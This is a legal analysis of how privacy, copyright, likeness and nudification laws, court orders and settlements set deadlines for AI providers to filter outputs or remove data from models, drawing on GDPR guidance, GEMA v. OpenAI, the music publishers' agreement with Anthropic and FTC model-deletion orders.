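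The singer's fame doesn't make her address a matter of public interest, and disclosing it could put her in danger. But retraining a large model to remove one address could cost millions of dollars. The guidance probably allows the provider to refuse to retrain immediately but requires it to install a robust filter, leave the address out of its next model, and explain the refusal to her.

The CNIL warns that if techniques for finding and removing data improve, companies may have to grant requests that they can refuse today. It doesn't say whether a company should reopen old requests without being asked. If companies don't have to, the singer would need to follow the research and ask again.

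### The dispute over retraining on request

In *Algorithms that forget*, Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023) take a stricter view than the CNIL of how the right to erasure applies to machine learning. Graßhoff and colleagues quote them as arguing that, because full retraining is the only current method with a theoretically proven guarantee of removing the data, people can request it under Article 17 and companies should carry it out to comply fully with the GDPR.

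Article 17 makes no exception for expense, which gives this argument some force. A company that built its model on unlawfully collected data would be in an awkward position arguing that the unlawful use must continue because stopping is too expensive.

The CNIL avoids this problem by treating erasure from a model as mainly a consequence of the right to object. That right already requires balancing the person's interests against the company's, so cost can count among the company's "compelling" grounds. Under the GDPR's preamble, data protection must also be balanced against other fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. This reasoning works fairly well when a person objects to lawful processing, but less well when the processing was unlawful from the beginning, because the text of that ground for erasure does not provide for balancing.

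The stricter view also faces a practical objection. If every valid request required a new model within three months, a provider with a steady flow of requests would have to retrain continually, at enormous expense, even for data that no user is ever likely to see. Retraining once for a batch of requests would solve part of this problem, and nothing in the quoted argument rules it out. Both sides regard retraining as the surest remedy, so their disagreement may be only about whether a company can refuse it indefinitely because of the cost.

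Juliussen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that cheaper methods could eventually make the dispute less important. Graßhoff and colleagues say "exact" machine unlearning offers a formal guarantee that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. Approximate methods are cheaper but carry no such guarantee. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, find that approximate methods and output suppression often lack the precision that the right to erasure demands. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* calls it debatable whether approximation would count as complete and permanent erasure.

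The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on any of this. Until it does, a provider in France can plan around the CNIL's guidance, but that guidance doesn't bind courts, and an authority in another country could be stricter.

### What the 2025 review found about deadlines

In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests. Nine conducted formal investigations and 23 gathered facts, according to the EDPB. They contacted 7,943 controllers and received 764 answers, more than half from public bodies. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average".

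That rating may be too generous. In most countries, answering was voluntary, and the EDPB lists fear of an investigation among the possible reasons for low response rates. About 70% of respondents had received fewer than ten erasure requests a year, so their answers are weak evidence about a chatbot provider with millions of users.

Still, the review found problems that would affect any company's ability to meet the deadline. Seventeen authorities reported controllers whose procedures for erasure requests were missing, incomplete or outdated. Some staff lacked the training to recognise a request, so the month could easily run out before anyone started work on it. Some controllers took extra time without telling the person, although they must give notice to extend the deadline. The EDPB praises organisations that measure the percentage of requests they answer within one month, or within three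 when they have extended the deadline. It would be useful if AI companies published the same figures.

Back-ups are the closest parallel to a trained model in these findings. Half of the authorities had concerns about how controllers delete data from back-ups. Many controllers wait until a newer back-up overwrites the old one, as an AI company might wait for its next training run. One authority found an organisation deleting data in stages over such long periods that it was difficult to say whether erasure had happened "without undue delay". The EDPB is considering guidance on what that phrase means for back-ups. If it is still unclear for ordinary files, companies and authorities have little guidance on how to apply it to a model.

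Several authorities also found that some controllers claimed to have anonymised data when they had only masked part of it or replaced names with codes. This is a reason to be cautious when a provider says its model is anonymous.

### Complaints and orders against chatbot makers

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, set the best-known deadlines for a chatbot. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there. According to heise online, one reason for the order was that OpenAI's mass use of personal data for training wasn't transparent and didn't comply with the GDPR.

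On 11 April the Garante listed conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain its use of data to the public, including people who had never used ChatGPT. It also had to give people a way to object to the use of their data and to have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. Later deadlines applied to a publicity campaign and age checks, the last at the end of September.

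OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, less than three weeks after receiving the conditions. Most of what it had delivered by then was notices and forms, and it told the Garante that it could erase inaccurate information but couldn't yet correct it. A regulator can therefore get a company to open a channel for requests within weeks, but the episode provides little evidence of how long the company needs to change what a model has learned.

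The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI and an order to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The findings concerned issues such as the legal basis for training, transparency and age checks, rather than late answers to erasure requests.

Two complaints by the privacy group noyb have tested the right to erasure more directly. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying it could block the date only by blocking everything about the person. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. By then,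 ChatGPT had started searching the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information could still be in the model.

Both complaints concern invented statements, so deleting a training record may achieve nothing. No authority appears to have publicly ordered a chatbot maker to retrain a model because of one person's request.

### California's 45 days

California has the most relevant American deadline. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a business must respond to a verifiable deletion request within 45 days. It can take another 45 if necessary, provided it tells the person within the first period. It must also confirm receipt of the request within ten business days. The 90-day maximum is close to the GDPR's three months, but a business under the CCPA has more time before it needs an extension.

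An amendment to the law, in effect since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. This avoids some of the argument about whether weights contain personal data, so a business in California can't escape the law just because the singer's address exists only as numbers in a model.

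But the deletion right is much narrower than the definition, because it covers only personal information that the business collected from the consumer. If the singer typed her address into the chatbot and the provider used that conversation for training, she has a good claim. If the provider copied the address from a fan site, the right probably doesn't apply, because the provider didn't collect the address from her. The CCPA also excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information, which weakens her case further. Since developers take much of their training data from the public web, the 45-day deadline may not apply to most of the personal data in a large language model.

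The CCPA doesn't specify what deleting data from a model involves. California's regulations allow a business to leave data in a back-up until it restores the back-up or next uses it for certain purposes. A provider would have a weak case for comparing a model to a back-up, since a chatbot uses its weights every time it answers a question.

### EU proposals to accept protected outputs

The EU may soon approve something similar to the CNIL's compromise for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that end up in an AI system although the developer tried to keep them out. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that would require a company that finds such data to remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the company would have to protect the data "without undue delay" from appearing in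 outputs or reaching third parties.

The member states agreed on their own version on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that this version would also require companies to delete sensitive data they find, or to keep it out of outputs if deletion is technically impossible. If that summary reflects the exact wording, the member states' test is much stricter than the Commission's, because retraining without a particular record is nearly always technically possible for a company that has kept its training data, however expensive that is.

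Neither version would directly settle the singer's case, because a home address isn't sensitive data under the GDPR. Providers would presumably argue that if a filter is acceptable for medical records, it should be acceptable for an address. She could reply that the rule covers data that companies find by accident and doesn't change Article 17 for people who ask for erasure.

The package could also change her chances of objecting successfully. According to KIberblick, the member states' text would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI, and would keep the right to object. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, so she would not have had to argue over compelling grounds. noyb complains in *AI* (2026) that the member states merely refer to the existing Article 21, which would apply anyway. If noyb is right, the text would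 give companies a firmer legal basis for training without giving people a new way to opt out.

None of this is law yet. The member states still have to negotiate with the Commission and the European Parliament, and KIberblick expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. A provider that filters the singer's address instead of removing it still has to justify that choice under the existing GDPR.

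## Laws that reach the generator itself

The GDPR applies to a model only if it contains or processes personal data. Other rules regulate generators directly, including what a company must do when its model produces something unlawful. The main ones set no fixed deadline for fixing a model, although China once proposed three months.

### China's three-month proposal

In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Under Article 15, a provider that found content that broke the rules, or received user reports of it, would have to filter the content or take a similar measure. Within three months, it would also have to prevent the model from generating the content again, through methods such as "optimization training" (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, English translation by DigiChina,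 2023).

Optimization training means training an existing model further, which costs far less than building a new one. A provider could, for example, train its chatbot on many requests for the publisher's lyric, each paired with a refusal. Under the draft, providers were therefore expected to add a filter first and change the weights soon afterwards. The CNIL's guidance follows the same order, but lets a company delay the second step until it next retrains its model.

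Article 13 of the draft would have helped the singer too. It would have required providers to stop generating outputs they learned were infringing someone's likeness, reputation or privacy, and to deal "promptly" with requests to correct, delete or mask personal information.

The final rules, which took effect on 15 August 2023, contain no three-month deadline. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to act "promptly", for example by stopping its generation and removing it, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The provider must also correct the problem through measures such as optimization training, and report it to the authorities.

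The main problem with the draft was probably that it required providers to prevent repeat generation. Further training can make a chatbot much less likely to recite a lyric, but it can't rule it out. The final text only requires providers to make corrections. The three-month deadline was probably a smaller problem, since a company can usually complete a round of further training in that time, and "promptly" could mean even less.

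The draft's deadline would also have applied to a large number of outputs. Article 4 required generated content to be true and accurate, so any false answer that a user reported could have started the three-month deadline. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. If users reported one wrong answer in a hundred, the provider would face 1,000 new deadlines a day. Under the final rules, providers should improve accuracy, but Article 14 covers only illegal content.

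The final rules are also more lenient toward the industry overall. They call for "tolerant and cautious" management of generative AI and exempt companies that don't offer it to the public in mainland China. The regulators may have dropped the deadline partly for economic reasons, so its removal is weak evidence of what engineers can do in three months.

The final rules do require each provider to set up a complaints portal and publish its own time limits for responding. The singer could look up a provider's deadline before complaining, but the provider chooses that deadline, and it covers the response to her complaint, which may come well before any change to the model. China has since added other rules, such as mandatory labels for AI-generated content from September 2025, but labeling one fake clip of her doesn't stop the service from making another.

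### The EU's copyright code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is similarly vague about response times. Signing it is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Companies that sign its copyright chapter agree to name a contact point for rights holders and to accept electronic complaints about breaches of the chapter's commitments. They promise to handle these complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time".

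One of those commitments is to use proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material. The publisher could therefore complain that a signatory's chatbot reproduces the publisher's lyric. The code lets the company choose the safeguard, so a filter would probably be enough, even if the lyric remains in the weights.

A signatory doesn't have to act on a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or identical to one it has already answered from the same rights holder. If the publisher later finds a prompt that gets around the filter, it should describe the new prompt in detail so that the company can't dismiss the second complaint as a repeat.

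The singer could use this mechanism for her recordings, but not for her face, which copyright doesn't protect. The mechanism also depends on which companies have signed the code. In the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter.

### Which tools the NO FAKES Act would cover

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) addresses the singer's wish to stop digital replicas of herself. The bipartisan bill would give every person the right to decide who may use replicas of them. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported an amended version on 24 June 2026. At that stage, the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law.

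The bill would create liability for two activities. One is making a replica available to the public without permission. The other is offering the public a tool for copying particular people without permission. A tool would fall into this category if it met any one of three tests:

- its maker designed it primarily to produce replicas of one or more "specifically identified" people
- it has only limited commercial purpose or use apart from producing such replicas
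- its maker promotes it for producing them, or knows that a partner is doing so.

The bill would protect the makers of all other tools. If a user of a general-purpose generator published a fake clip of the singer, the company wouldn't be liable merely because it had supplied the generator. The singer's options would therefore depend on the product:

| Product | Likely status under the bill | What the singer could get |
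|---|---|---|
| An app that sells an imitation of her voice under her name | A tool for copying her | Withdrawal of the app by its maker or by an app store |
| A video service that animates any face or voice that users supply | A general tool | No block on new clips, though she could pursue users who publish them |
| The same service, with advertisements promising that it can make her sing anything | A tool for copying her, because of the advertisements | Withdrawal of the service, or perhaps only of the advertised feature |
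| The same service, with a public gallery of users' clips | A general tool, but the company also makes the clips public | Removal of the clips that she identifies |
| A site where a user has uploaded a model trained on her voice | A host of a tool for copying her | Removal of that model |

A service that only clones voices from short samples is harder to classify, because it exists to make replicas but the company doesn't choose whose voice to copy. The singer could argue that a user "specifically identifies" her by uploading one of her recordings. The company could answer that its customers include people who clone their own voices and audiobook narrators who have agreed to the cloning. The company's reading seems closer to the text, because the tests concern what the tool is for, and an upload shows only what one user did with it.

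If courts agreed, the bill would do little about the tools most likely to copy the singer, because generators can now work from a single upload and nobody needs to build one specifically to copy her.

There is still a case for protecting general tools. A company that receives a photo can't easily tell whether the person in it has agreed to a video. The bill also exempts some unauthorised replicas, including certain uses in news reports, documentaries, satire and parody. If companies were liable for every unlawful clip, many would probably block all real faces, even in lawful clips. But protecting general tools means the singer has to deal with users one at a time, even when they all use the same service.

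Congress could instead require general services to stop copying anyone who asks them to stop. The bill doesn't do this. It says that online services have no duty to monitor for replicas, beyond the limited search for matching copies that it expects of some platforms. That search relies on digital fingerprints, so it wouldn't find a new clip of her. It also covers copies of a replica but not copies of a tool, so she would need to send another notice if someone uploaded the model of her voice again.

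### What "feasible" would mean

The bill calls for companies to act "as soon as technologically and practically feasible" but doesn't define the phrase. For online services it adds "for that provider", so a large platform with staff on duty all night would presumably have less time than a firm with two employees.

The time allowed should be short because the required action is fairly simple. A company has to remove a clip or a tool, or disable access to it, and can do either without changing a model's weights. Switching off an app that runs on the company's own servers may take minutes once someone decides to do it. A court might therefore expect a large company to act faster than the 48 hours the TAKE IT DOWN Act allows for intimate images. If the bill had required companies to remove the singer's voice from a model's weights, the same deadline wording could have allowed months.

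The deadline would run from different points for different companies. A platform that hosts other people's material would have to act once its registered agent received a valid notice. The singer's notice would need to identify her, give the location of the clip or tool, and state her good-faith belief that it is unauthorised and that none of the exemptions applies. Her record company could also send the notice if it had an exclusive contract with her. The bill includes penalties for false notices.

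A company that isn't an "online service" as the bill defines it would escape liability if it removed the material as soon as feasible after it actually knew about the problem. The maker of an app that imitates the singer under her name, without her permission, would have trouble using this defence. It knew what it was selling from the first day, so it could hardly say that the time began with her letter.

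A flexible standard sets no fixed limit that companies can treat as permission to wait. But it gives the singer no date after which she can say the company is late. The company also knows much more than she does about what it can do. A firm that never built a way to switch off a single voice might truthfully say that doing so quickly wasn't feasible, and the bill doesn't specify whether a court should compare it with better-prepared competitors.

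The proposed damages would give platforms a reason to prepare. For a tool that copies particular people, a platform would owe at least $25,000 if it had made a good-faith effort to follow the notice procedure, and at least $750,000 if it hadn't. In either case, the singer could instead claim her actual losses plus the profits from the unauthorised use, if the total was higher. The bill would presume that certain platforms, mainly those built around user uploads, lacked good faith if they failed to register an agent within 90 days.

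If a platform removed an upload, the uploader could send a counter-notice with a notarised signature. The platform could then choose to restore the material, but no sooner than 14 days after receiving the counter-notice, and it would have to remove the material again if the singer sued. The DMCA favours uploaders more, since it requires the platform to restore the material if nobody sues.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

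Intimate images are the main area where lawmakers have gone further and banned the tools. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, since 2 December 2026 companies may not offer AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material, or that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without the depicted person's consent. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

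The ban, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the AI Act, can also apply to general-purpose generators and not just apps that advertise themselves as nudifiers. A company may not offer a system intended to produce such material. It also may not offer a general-purpose generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of it without significant technical changes, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that the company observes or that others report.

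If users could make intimate clips of the singer with the video service, the company would have to show that it had suitable safeguards, even if she had never contacted it. The regulation's preamble lists possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and giving people a way to report misuse. Under the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The service therefore wouldn't necessarily be illegal just because one determined user got around the safeguards.

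Once the singer reports a trick that works, the company needs to be able to correct it, but the regulation sets no deadline for doing so. A company that has already installed filters can probably block one prompt within hours, but blocking all its variations could take much longer. The Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and it would help if the final version indicated how fast a correction should be.

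Reports about an open-weight model are harder to handle, since its developer can't add a filter to copies that people run on their own computers. According to the preamble, corrective measures must be reasonable for the particular system, given how the developer released it. This probably means the developer should do more before release, such as removing sexual images from the training data. If someone later trains a downloaded copy to make fake nudes, the original developer could argue that this was a significant technical modification.

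The ban covers only realistic depictions, and it does not cover a fake video of the singer performing in her usual clothes. It applies to people who use AI systems only if they are "deployers" who set out to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so if a man makes a fake nude of a former partner at home, any liability would come from other laws.

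The singer can complain to the authorities or go to court herself, according to the European Commission. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. Enforcement could still be slow. Only the Commission's AI Office supervises some systems, and national authorities that want action on one of them have to ask the Office. The preamble gives it up to four months to tell them whether it intends to act.

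A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but the count shows that many sites didn't withdraw on their own. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services. These companies may be easier to reach than the app makers, some of whom could be hard to identify or based outside the EU.

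### Minnesota's ban and xAI's challenge

Minnesota's nudification ban, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). The state Senate passed the law unanimously, and all but one House member supported it.

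xAI sued the state on 27 July. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech on the basis of content and covers too much. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* sets out what followed. On 31 July, the day before the law took effect, the district court refused to block it temporarily, pointing out that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. On 4 September the court also refused a longer block, because of the delay and because xAI hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge, Donovan Frank, found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

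A federal appeals court disagreed on 2 October and paused enforcement while xAI's appeal continues. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the court considers the law unconstitutional or merely wants to keep things as they were until it decides.

The appeal could affect how other states write their bans. Minnesota says it passed the law because of the "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made by products like Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. A state has a strong interest in preventing that, and removal after publication does nothing about images that users keep or send privately. xAI says Grok Imagine already has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. Under the EU's ban, a company can defend itself by showing that its protections are good enough. If Minnesota's law allows no such defence, a company could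 owe a large penalty whenever a user got past its filters, and might respond by refusing to edit any photo of a person.

xAI has also begun suing users who, it alleges, evaded Grok's blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent, MPR News reports. These lawsuits may deter some people, but they start only after a user has already made the images.

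## Deadlines in court orders and settlements

When no statute sets a deadline for fixing a model, a judge has to decide the timing or the two sides have to agree on it, and the outcomes have varied widely. A German court refused to give OpenAI any extra time. A group of American music publishers and Anthropic agreed on a complaints procedure with no fixed deadline. The FTC has made companies delete whole models by a set date.

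### The ban on nine lyrics

GEMA's case against OpenAI concerned nine lyrics by nine songwriters, including Herbert Grönemeyer, Reinhard Mey and Rolf Zuckowski. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), notes that ChatGPT didn't search the web when GEMA's lawyers asked it for the lyrics, so the words had to come from the model.

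OpenAI replied that GEMA's lawyers had provoked the answers by repeating their questions and by setting up versions of ChatGPT with instructions to act as an expert on song lyrics. As an example of provocation, OpenAI gave the chatbot 13 small puzzles whose combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this example helped GEMA, because the puzzles supplied the lyrics almost word by word, while GEMA's lawyers had done little more than name a song.

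Under German copyright law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to people, directly or through a device. The court found that the weights meet this definition because the lyrics are fixed in them and a chatbot can display the lyrics. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which stores a compressed version of a song, and to a type of JPEG that scatters a picture's information across the file. GEMA therefore didn't have to show which weights held which lyric. OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, but the court held that the exception covers copies made to prepare an analysis, not lyrics that stay in the finished model, because those don't serve any further analysis.

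The resulting order mainly requires OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its language models, and to stop reproducing them or making them available in ChatGPT's answers. Each breach can lead to a fine of up to €250,000. A filter might satisfy the second requirement, but not the first. To meet the first, OpenAI would have to get a licence, remove the lyrics from the model or stop using the model.

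The court found that a 15-word passage from Grönemeyer's "Männer" and the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" were each original enough for copyright protection. Both are shorter than the minimum of about 37 words that researchers usually use, so a filter set to that length could miss both.

### Why OpenAI got no grace period

German courts can grant the losing side an *Aufbrauchfrist* (roughly, "using-up period"), a limited time in which it may continue the banned conduct. A manufacturer could use that time, for example, to get through its stock of infringing packaging. The Munich judges took their test from a 2016 patent ruling. Under that test, a court considers whether an immediate ban would cause the infringer disproportionate harm, and whether the rights holder could reasonably tolerate the infringement for a while longer.

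OpenAI asked for at least six months because of the development work involved. It argued that current research offered no way to make a model unlearn a particular text. It also suggested that it might have to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany, which would harm education, research and the economy.

The court refused mainly because OpenAI had already had time to train a new model while the case was going on. GEMA sent its warning letter on 6 November 2024, 370 days before the judgment, and OpenAI itself said that training a new model takes six months. The warnings about Germany didn't persuade the judges either, because other companies offer similar chatbots and OpenAI could avoid the ban by buying a licence. The judges left open whether a copyright ban can ever be disproportionate, since OpenAI hadn't shown any special hardship.

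In effect, the court counted the time from the warning letter, which helps rights holders. The publisher in the earlier example should name its lyric in its first letter to the chatbot's provider and keep proof of the date, because a court may later ask what the provider could have done since then.

The approach is harder on providers. The judges acknowledge that Germany's highest courts haven't settled how copyright applies to models and that experts have no clearly prevailing view. A provider that honestly believes a letter is wrong would still have to start retraining, or risk having no time left if it loses. When discussing negligence, the judges say that a company can't excuse itself by pointing to unsettled law unless it had no reason to expect a court to disagree with it.

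The six-month figure came from OpenAI, which had no reason to understate it, but it describes how long training takes and doesn't show that the new model would be free of the lyrics. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, nine months after the letter. The case concerned only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the court didn't decide whether GPT-5 had also memorised the lyrics.

As a compromise, a court could give the company six months to replace the model on condition that it blocks the lyrics immediately. The rights holder would have some protection during the grace period, whereas a manufacturer selling off its old stock can't offer any.

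German law also lets some infringers pay compensation instead of stopping, but only if they acted neither deliberately nor negligently. OpenAI couldn't use this option because the court concluded that it had known about memorisation since 2021. That year, researchers extracted more than 600 verbatim passages of training data from its earlier model GPT-2, and OpenAI helped confirm that they were genuine.

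### What has changed since the judgment

OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, less than six months after the warning letter. LG München I gives no reason for the removal, but OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT worldwide at that time, so the letter probably wasn't the cause.

The removal didn't protect OpenAI from the ban. German courts presume that a company that has infringed will do so again unless it signs an unconditional promise to stop, backed by a penalty, and OpenAI hadn't signed one. A provider that replaces a model without signing such a promise may therefore still face an order covering its later models.

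OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to HLC's legal case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. GEMA can enforce the ban in the meantime if it provides security of €200,000 for each of the two main parts. The security protects OpenAI because GEMA could have to compensate it for losses from enforcement if the higher court overturns the judgment.

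OpenAI wanted the security to cover its lost profits for about 18 months, until the appeal hearing and decision. The judges again pointed to OpenAI's own estimate that training a new model would take six months. They reasoned that a company has to limit its losses, so OpenAI could train a new model and would lose at most six months of profits. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly supported its figures. A much higher security might have made the ban unenforceable in practice until the appeal was over.

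It isn't publicly clear whether GEMA has enforced the ban or whether OpenAI has trained a model without the nine lyrics. The case shows how much time a court allowed, but without that information it provides little evidence of how long the work takes.

The same court's July 2026 judgment against Suno, LG München I (2026), extends to copies made in the United States for training. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges spent 30 pages on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of a work without permission. They found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs. Because the ban covers training itself, Suno couldn't comply by training a replacement model on the same recordings. That judgment isn't final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the music site laut.de.

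### The agreement between music publishers and Anthropic

In October 2023, Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They claimed rights in millions of songs and listed 500 of them in the complaint. A month later they asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. The case moved from Tennessee to California, and by the end of 2024 no judge had ruled on the request.

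The two sides settled part of the dispute themselves in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee approved on 2 January 2025, more than 13 months after the publishers first asked for an injunction. Anthropic promised to keep its existing "guardrails", the agreement's term for measures meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, and to apply similar ones to new models and products. It may change them as long as they don't become materially less effective.

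The agreement also lets a publisher complain to Anthropic in writing, at any time while the case continues, if it finds that Claude still outputs one of its lyrics. Anthropic must respond "expeditiously" and investigate, and the publisher must cooperate, presumably by sharing the prompts it used. Anthropic must then give a detailed written answer that explains when and how it will fix the problem, or states clearly that it won't. The publisher can also ask the judge to intervene quickly.

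This procedure suits a chatbot better than a DMCA notice does. The publisher only has to report that the guardrails aren't working, not give the location of a file. It can complain about any lyric it owns or controls, including lyrics from songs that aren't among the 500. The agreement also covers future models, so the publisher doesn't have to negotiate again whenever Anthropic releases one.

But none of the steps has a deadline in days. The agreement says only that Anthropic will "ultimately" provide its written answer. The company also chooses the date for the fix, which makes some sense because it knows whether the problem needs a small change to a filter or something bigger. Once the date is in writing, the publisher can show the judge a definite date. It's less clear what happens if Anthropic misses it. The judge can enforce the agreement, but the agreement requires Anthropic to state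 when it will act and doesn't expressly make a late fix a breach.

The agreement doesn't require any change to the weights, and Anthropic admits no wrongdoing in it. Its complaints procedure lasts only as long as the lawsuit, so the publishers will need a new agreement or a final order to keep it.

### Why the publishers didn't get a wider injunction

The publishers had also asked the court to stop Anthropic from training future models on their lyrics, but Judge Lee refused in March 2025.

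One problem with the publishers' request for an injunction against Anthropic was that it was too vague. They wanted the injunction to cover far more than the 500 listed songs, including works they might acquire later, so Anthropic would have had trouble knowing which lyrics to leave out. GEMA avoided this problem in Munich by attaching its nine lyrics to the claim.

The judge also found that the publishers hadn't shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money couldn't make good later. The publishers argued that unlicensed training was damaging the market for licences. The judge answered that this assumed AI companies need a licence, which depends on whether training is fair use. If the publishers eventually win, Anthropic can pay them damages.

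The refusal doesn't mean the judge considered the training lawful. A preliminary injunction is an exceptional measure, whereas GEMA won its ban after a full first-instance case. Still, the publishers' experience suggests that a rights holder has a better chance of getting a quick order about a chatbot's answers than about its training.

The fair use question is now before the judge. In March 2026 the publishers asked her to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed their rights in 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). In its own request, filed in April, Anthropic argues that the training is fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The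 Munich court rejected a similar argument about users, because someone who types a simple question doesn't determine the words of the answer.

At a hearing in late October 2026, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the types of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She doesn't appear to have ruled yet. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in early November a federal judge in California dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs, apparently in a separate case. The publishers can amend and refile those claims.

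If Judge Lee finds that the training was lawful but that some of Claude's answers weren't, making the complaints procedure permanent would be an obvious remedy. If she finds the training unlawful, the publishers can ask again for an order that affects the models themselves.

### Fixed dates for deleting whole models

The FTC has set more definite deadlines. Several of its settlements require companies to delete data they obtained improperly and any models or algorithms they built from it.

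The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had used millions of facial images from users' photos to develop face recognition technology and had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The 2021 order gave the company 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' biometric data. The company also had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

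A 2022 settlement applied the same remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The companies had to destroy any models or algorithms developed from data the app had collected from children.

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid got less time than Everalbum. A settlement announced in December 2023 gave it 45 days to delete the images from its face recognition system and any models or algorithms derived from them. Rite Aid had used the system in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters, with a database of tens of thousands of people, and the system had produced thousands of false matches.

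These deadlines are short partly because the companies had to delete the whole model, so they didn't need to find out which weights had come from which photo or keep the rest of the system working. Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition in 2020, so it could delete the system without disrupting its stores. All of these companies also agreed to their orders, which suggests they expected to be able to comply.

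None of the systems covered by the FTC's orders was a general-purpose generative model. OpenAI could presumably delete all its copies of a chatbot model within 90 days, but doing so to remove nine lyrics would end the service for millions of people. The orders are good evidence of how fast a company can destroy a model, but weak evidence of how fast it can remove one person or work from a model it wants to keep.

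### Choosing between the approaches

| | Immediate ban | Negotiated procedure | Fixed deletion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | GEMA and OpenAI | Music publishers and Anthropic | The FTC's orders against Everalbum and Rite Aid |
| What the company must do | Stop reproducing nine lyrics in its models and answers | Keep its guardrails working and deal with complaints | Delete the data and the models built from them |
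| Time allowed | No grace period after the judgment | "Expeditiously", with the company naming a date for the fix | 90 days for Everalbum's models, 45 for Rite Aid's |
| If the company doesn't comply | Fines of up to €250,000 per breach | The publishers can go back to the judge | The FTC can seek civil penalties |

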